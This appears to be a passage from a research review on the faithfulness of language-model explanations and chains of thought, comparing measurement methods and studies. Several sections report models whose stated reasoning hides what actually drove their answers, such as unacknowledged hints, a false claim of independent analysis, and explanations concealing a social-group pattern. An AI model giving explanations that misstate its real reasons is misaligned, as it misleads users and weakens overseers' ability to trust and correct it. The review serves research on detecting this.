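| Filler tokens | replaces the chain of thought with dots and sees how far the model's confidence in its answer falls | 29 |
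| Early answering | cuts the chain of thought short and does the same | 18 |
| Adding mistakes | inserts an error into the chain of thought | 13 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation | 12 |
| Paraphrasing | rewords the chain of thought, which should not affect the answer | 8 |
| CC-SHAP, later explanation | makes the same comparison for an explanation written after the answer | 5 |
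| Simulatability | sees whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 3 |

Even the best measure, filler tokens, was far from reliable. It gave the faithful explanation the higher score 83% and 89% of the time on the fact-checking task, but only 68% and 59% of the time on multi-step questions. It also worked only when it measured confidence. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether Qwen's answer changed, as the original version of the test does, its score on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50, no better than chance.

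All of this assumes that the edit changed the model's reasoning as intended. The main editing method was to put the new fact in the prompt. To check that this worked, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher likelihood than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but on analogies it did so less than half the time, probably because the edits contradicted well-known capitals. They therefore call the analogy results unreliable. The filler-tokens measure still beat every other chain-of-thought measure on the remaining three tasks for both models, so its first place doesn't depend on the analogies.

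The check is fairly weak, because a sentence that repeats a fact from the prompt will be unsurprising whether or not the model used that fact to answer. The researchers also used a program to write most of the explanations, because the models' own explanations often left out the edited fact. One could test the assumption by changing the edited fact again, so that Rihanna is now a singer, and checking whether the answer becomes "yes".

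The method cannot test measures that change the input and ask for a new explanation, because the prepared pairs no longer apply. That excludes measures like Cheah and colleagues' correlation between influence and mention, which come closest to testing whether a model names the features it uses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* raises a broader concern that the ground truth in recent tests of this kind is tied to particular tasks and ways of constructing them. A measure that ranks first on edited facts may not rank first on arithmetic.

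### Explanations of the wrong algorithm

Another approach trains a model so that a checker's findings can be read from the model's internal states as it writes an explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tried this with small models that read code, explained it in prose and stated facts about it in fixed tags. A checker supplied the true facts, such as how running time grows with input length. During training, a simple classifier also had to recover these facts from the model's internal states over the words of the explanation. The classifier was right 98.6% of the time across twelve kinds of fact with this extra training goal, compared with 28.6% without it.

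In a later run with GPT-2, the classifier recovered the facts perfectly, but the explanations were still wrong. For selection sort, a sorting method whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model's tags were correct, but its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time. The explanations Ananthula and Kumarappan reviewed gave the right running time in only about 18% of cases, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

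Much of this failure was built into the experiment, because the model learned to write from explanations that the researchers had deliberately matched with the wrong code. The extra training goal's failure to correct the prose is more informative. Making this goal 10,000 times as important left the text unchanged, because the classifier succeeded almost at once and then provided no further training signal.

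Ananthula and Kumarappan call an explanation unfaithful here when its prose and tags refer to different algorithms. They did not test whether the tags depended on the prose, but they did test dependence in a simpler invented task by replacing the model's internal states over an explanation with those from another case. This changed the model's stated claim in 73% to 89% of cases after the extra training and in 31% without it. An explanation's internal states can therefore influence what the model states next, but this doesn't show that the explanation is true.

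In a further experiment, Ananthula and Kumarappan used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They paired valid proofs with false explanations of why they failed, and invalid proofs with false explanations of why they worked. A classifier trained on the explanations agreed with the explanation every time and was right about the proof in 1% of cases.

### Using the reasoning and naming the features

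An answer can depend entirely on a chain of thought that leaves out a feature the model used. Suppose the pendulum model from the first section, which relies on mass, is given a heavy pendulum 0.8 m long. It writes that the pendulum is 1.2 m long and so takes more than 2 seconds to swing, and it answers "slow". If a researcher changes the 1.2 in the chain of thought to 0.8, the model answers "fast", so the answer depends on the written reasoning. But the model wrote the wrong length because the pendulum was heavy, and the chain of thought never mentions mass. If the pendulum had been light, the model would have written 0.8 and answered "fast".

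The reverse happens too. When multiplying 7967 × 1000, Zhu and colleagues' model wrote out the digits and carries but did not get its answer from them.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. It must be sufficient, meaning that the answer can be predicted from it; complete, meaning that once it is known, the prompt gives no further information about the answer; and necessary, meaning that changing it changes the answer. They point out that a necessary chain of thought can still omit relevant information from the prompt.

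The pendulum example meets all three conditions because the false length determines the answer, the prompt has no further effect on the answer, and changing the length changes the answer. Completeness in this sense requires the influence of mass to pass through the text, but the text doesn't have to mention mass. The swap test from the first section would expose the omission. With synthetic data, a program could also compare the stated length with the record and immediately find that it is false.

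The same distinction may explain a result from Jia and colleagues, who compared two models on natural questions with hints, using cases where the hint had changed the answer. Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. But the DeepSeek model scored higher on one measure of necessity, which hides the chain of thought and records how much the answer probabilities shift. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is unreliable. It may be, but a model can also depend heavily on its chain of thought and still seldom mention a hint.

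Training a model to depend on its reasoning may still encourage it to name what it uses. Jia and colleagues trained models on tasks that included arithmetic problems with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. During training updates, some of their methods stopped the model from learning to take its answer directly from the prompt. They report that their methods made shortcuts more visible in the chain of thought, although they rewarded the model only for right answers and never for mentioning the guess.

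## Whether the findings carry over to open-ended work

No formula determines the right answer when a model assesses a real job applicant or suggests a treatment for a real patient, so researchers can't check the model's stated reasons against one. They can still change the input and see which changes affect the answer. This measurement is less precise than with synthetic data, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real case and changing one feature may change others.

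The studies closest to the synthetic ones use natural questions with a few fixed answers, so it is clear whether an answer changes. A report or a long conversation has no single answer to compare in this way, so even good results on these questions leave most open-ended work untested.

### Effects estimated from rewritten questions

In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues used one language model to rewrite questions for another. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as two candidates' ages, and wrote new versions that changed or removed one concept and kept the rest. The tested model answered every version 50 times and explained its answers. The causal effect of a concept C in a question x is

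CE(x, C) = average over new values c′ of KL(answers when C = c′ ‖ answers to x)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answer probabilities are identical and increases as they differ more. The explanation-implied effect, EE, is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts, so a model scores well if it mentions influential concepts more often than the others.

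One question, from a set designed to reveal social bias, describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
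| the event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| how rich each man was | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as its reason. When the men's wealth was removed from the question, it often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to judge people by social group, and that its explanations hide this. Earlier work on these questions had not reported the pattern.

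GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had three quarters as much effect as the men's actions. A correlation across three concepts can be high even when the explanations leave out an influential one. To reduce noise in the scores, Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pulls each question's score toward the dataset average. Without this adjustment, GPT-4o's correlation would be −0.50.

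These are the scores for whole datasets, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each dataset had only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap so much that GPT-3.5's lead may be due to chance. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes in the rewriting and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. When Mayne and colleagues applied the same method to breast-cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients.

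### Hints in ordinary questions

Another approach is to plant a feature in a natural question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions, each pointing to a particular answer. When a model gave that answer only with the hint present, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time, and others have quoted this figure as a measure of the model's faithfulness.

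Zaman and Srivastava object to that reading in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They first reproduced the result with three small models, which failed to mention an influential hint in at least 80% of cases. They then applied other tests to the same chains of thought. In one test, they replaced the text with three dots and counted the chain of thought as faithful if the answer changed, which happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% of cases in one setting.

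Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. It hardly rose with k for any of the three when the hint was in the question's metadata or took the form of black squares marking the answer. They infer that many omissions reflect incomplete reporting. But the chance rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. A model that mentions it in a random 13% of its chains of thought will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), yet a user who reads one chain of thought still has an 87% chance of not seeing it. The chance could have stayed nearly flat for the other hints because the models almost never mention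 them.

Their remaining evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with hint) − p(original question, original reasoning)

If the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.35 and 0.10, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.25. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The answers therefore depended partly on the written reasoning, but an answer can depend on false reasoning, as when the pendulum model wrote the wrong length. Zaman and Srivastava's more modest claim, that failing to mention a hint doesn't by itself prove unfaithfulness, is easier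 to accept.

### Who decides what counts as a mention

The reported rate also depends on the method used to classify the chain of thought. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models had switched to a hinted answer, and classified each in three ways. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a match raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

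| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| the model's own earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| what the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Most of the disagreement concerns texts in which the tested model mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that its own careful analysis also led to B. The pattern search counts such a text as an acknowledgment of the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't, because the tested model presents its own analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one fits the definition of faithfulness better. The model had given a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, unless its answer would have changed on a second run even with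 no hint.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5 27B came first of 12 by one method and seventh by another. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, though the studies also used different prompts and model versions.

The rate also depends on which text the classifier reads. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers they showed to users. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 11.8% of 10,506 influenced cases had no acknowledgment in either the reasoning or the answer. Users who see only the final answer will get much less faithful explanations than these models' reasoning would suggest.

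### Whether explanations help an observer

Hint tests work only while models fall for hints, and Mayne and colleagues expect this to become rarer. Their own measure asks how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior. They took 1,000 cases from each of seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and paired each with a real record that differed in at most two features. The observer, another language model, saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. If A is the observer's accuracy, the normalized simulatability gain is

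NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

An observer who improves from 70% to 79% has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall from 100%. An observer who knew Gemma 3 27B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 91.0%, compared with 34.9% for an observer given the model's explanations.

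Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. Roughly nine tenths of the benefit therefore came from information that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's decision process. The remaining difference may be evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, as Mayne and colleagues conclude.

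Using real records avoids impossible patients, but a false explanation can still predict a model's answers when features vary together, a problem that synthetic data can remove. The pendulum model goes by mass, but an observer who believes it goes by length will correctly predict 900 of its answers to the original 1,000 pendulums because length and mass usually match. Allowing only two features to change reduces this problem in records with many features, but related features can still change together.

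### Feature rankings on real tables

*Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) compared the importance that models assign to columns of a table with the effect of removing those columns. The researchers tested nine models on 15 datasets, most of them real. Each model labelled the rows of a table and then ranked its columns by importance. The researchers then removed one column at a time, ranked the columns by how far accuracy fell, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On a dataset about income, the correlation ranged from 0.55 for Gemma 3 4B to −0.54 for Mistral 7B.

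Li and colleagues conclude that models often give plausible explanations but act on other features. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt asked which features matter for predicting the target, not which ones the model had used. GPT-4.1 mini answered the prompt's question well on a diabetes dataset. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the statistical association between each feature and the label, and −0.10 with each feature's measured effect on the model's predictions.

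A fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a model uses a column. If removing the column turns ten wrong answers right and ten right answers wrong, accuracy stays the same even though the model used the column. Counting changed answers would avoid this problem.

### Differences between generated and natural tasks

Whoever writes a generator for synthetic data decides which features the data has, and so knows which ones to test. On natural questions, researchers can test only the features that they or a helper model think of. GPT-4o's list of concepts happened to include the men's wealth, but testing the concepts on a list can't rule out an influence that nobody thought to include.

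Natural cases also have more features. Changing each feature alone and each pair together takes 36 tests for eight features and 20,100 for 200. Each feature may also have only a small effect. On the income data, which has 14 features, removing any single column had almost the same small effect on GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy, so there was hardly any ranking of features for it to report. Explanations probably get worse as the number of features grows, but this is conjecture, since none of these studies varied only the number of features.

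Designers of synthetic tasks often choose rules that nobody could guess, whereas models already have beliefs about many real tasks. Those beliefs could make explanations look better, because a conventional reason will often be the true one. The success of explanations borrowed from other models is consistent with this. Existing beliefs can also cause errors, as when models in worlds with altered laws reverted to ordinary physics. Plunkett and colleagues' training improved reports of preferences that the models already had, so the ability isn't limited to invented rules. The net effect of existing beliefs on the verbalization gap is unknown.

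A real case may contain several sufficient reasons for the same answer. One of Matton and colleagues' medical questions describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She is anorexic, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned her refusal of treatment in 96% of its explanations, but removing it had an effect of only 0.10. That counts against the model's faithfulness, yet the other details point to the same diagnosis, so the refusal might matter a good deal if they were absent. Removing them together would test this. Redundancy doesn't explain why the model never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32).

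A model may also use something that people have no word for, such as a mixture of tone, length and phrasing. Its explanation could then be as honest as language allows and still score badly. This too is mostly conjecture, although Young's results hint at the difficulty. The classifiers disagreed about whether a model that chose the answer most consistent with the "expected format" was referring to the metadata, even though people do have a word for metadata.

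### Methods, rates and trained abilities

The method of changing an input and comparing the effect with the explanation carries over well, though it has to use estimates instead of exact counterfactuals. The rates do not carry over, so a 30-point gap on an invented rule is no basis for expecting a 30-point gap in a hospital. Even among natural tasks, the average NSG ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes, and all three models tested by Matton and colleagues scored lower on medicine than on social bias. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, concluded that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) found that models agreed only moderately on which languages and subtasks produced more faithful reasoning, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.52.

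A trained ability to explain may not carry over to open-ended work, because training usually covers a much narrower range of tasks than users bring. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this on a fairly wide range, using nine kinds of question about a model's own behavior on mathematics, programming, safety and social bias. In one case, a misleading sentence changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs, but the model predicted that it would make no difference. In another, closer to open-ended work, Claude Opus 4.7 had to estimate how often its code for a certain problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. It estimated 92%, but the true figure was 20%.

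Zeng and colleagues score models against a simple baseline. If only 5% of a model's answers change, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but earns no credit. They then used reinforcement learning to train three families of open models on examples from about 100 other datasets. Overall scores improved, and some of the improvement carried over to kinds of question left out of the training. They caution that the models may have learned general facts about how language models behave, without gaining access to their own reasons.

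*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that such training can connect explanations with behavior. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B to predict how its answers would change if part of the input were removed, using its behavior before training as the standard. The training slightly changed that behavior. On new cases where the old and new behavior differed, the explanations matched the new behavior 79% and 82% of the time on two tests of sycophancy and 63% on a test of refusals. A model that had only memorized its training data would have matched the old behavior. The effect disappeared when training did not also keep the model's answers close to the original ones. The new cases came from the same kinds of task as the training, so the result provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

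### Ranking the same models on both kinds of task

A synthetic test could still be useful if it ranked models correctly, even though its rates don't carry over. To check this, researchers would need to test the same models on generated and natural tasks and compare the rankings. No published study appears to have done this. Liu and colleagues' checks on MONK-1 and Mushroom covered only four models and did not measure which features the models used.

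Li and colleagues published scores that allow a rough comparison between synthetic and real data, because their datasets include MONK-1, whose labels come from a known rule. The table gives the correlation between stated and measured importance for six models, on MONK-1 and four sets of real records. The last row compares the models' ranking on each real dataset with their ranking on MONK-1.

| Model | MONK-1 | Income | Votes in Congress | Iris | Criminal risk |
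|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.80 | −0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.01 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.80 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.66 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 3B | −0.94 | −0.34 | −0.38 | −0.60 | −0.09 |
| Rank correlation with MONK-1 | | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.72 | −0.46 |

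Three of the four correlations are positive, but with six models a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Some of the scores are also mostly noise. Removing columns from MONK-1 barely changed Llama 3 3B's accuracy, so its score of −0.94 compares its stated ranking with an order based on tiny differences in accuracy.

A proper study would need at least 20 models. With 20, a correlation of about 0.45 would be enough. The study should ask every model which features changed its answer, measure how much the model uses a feature by counting how often its answer changes over repeated runs, and apply the same classifier to all the explanations. It should also keep the cases that models get wrong, because Pan and Pan showed that dropping them can inflate the scores.

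More capable models may explain better on both kinds of task, so the researchers should test whether models' ranking on the synthetic tasks predicts their ranking on the natural ones better than ordinary accuracy does. They should also measure each test's reliability by splitting its questions in half and comparing the scores on the two halves. If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation between them would be only about 0.6 even if the underlying match were perfect.

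If the rankings differed, researchers could use intermediate tasks to find the cause. They could keep the generated rule but write the cases as ordinary prose, as in LIBERTy, then add irrelevant details, and then replace the invented features with familiar ones. If the models' ranking changed at that last step, prior beliefs would be the likely cause.
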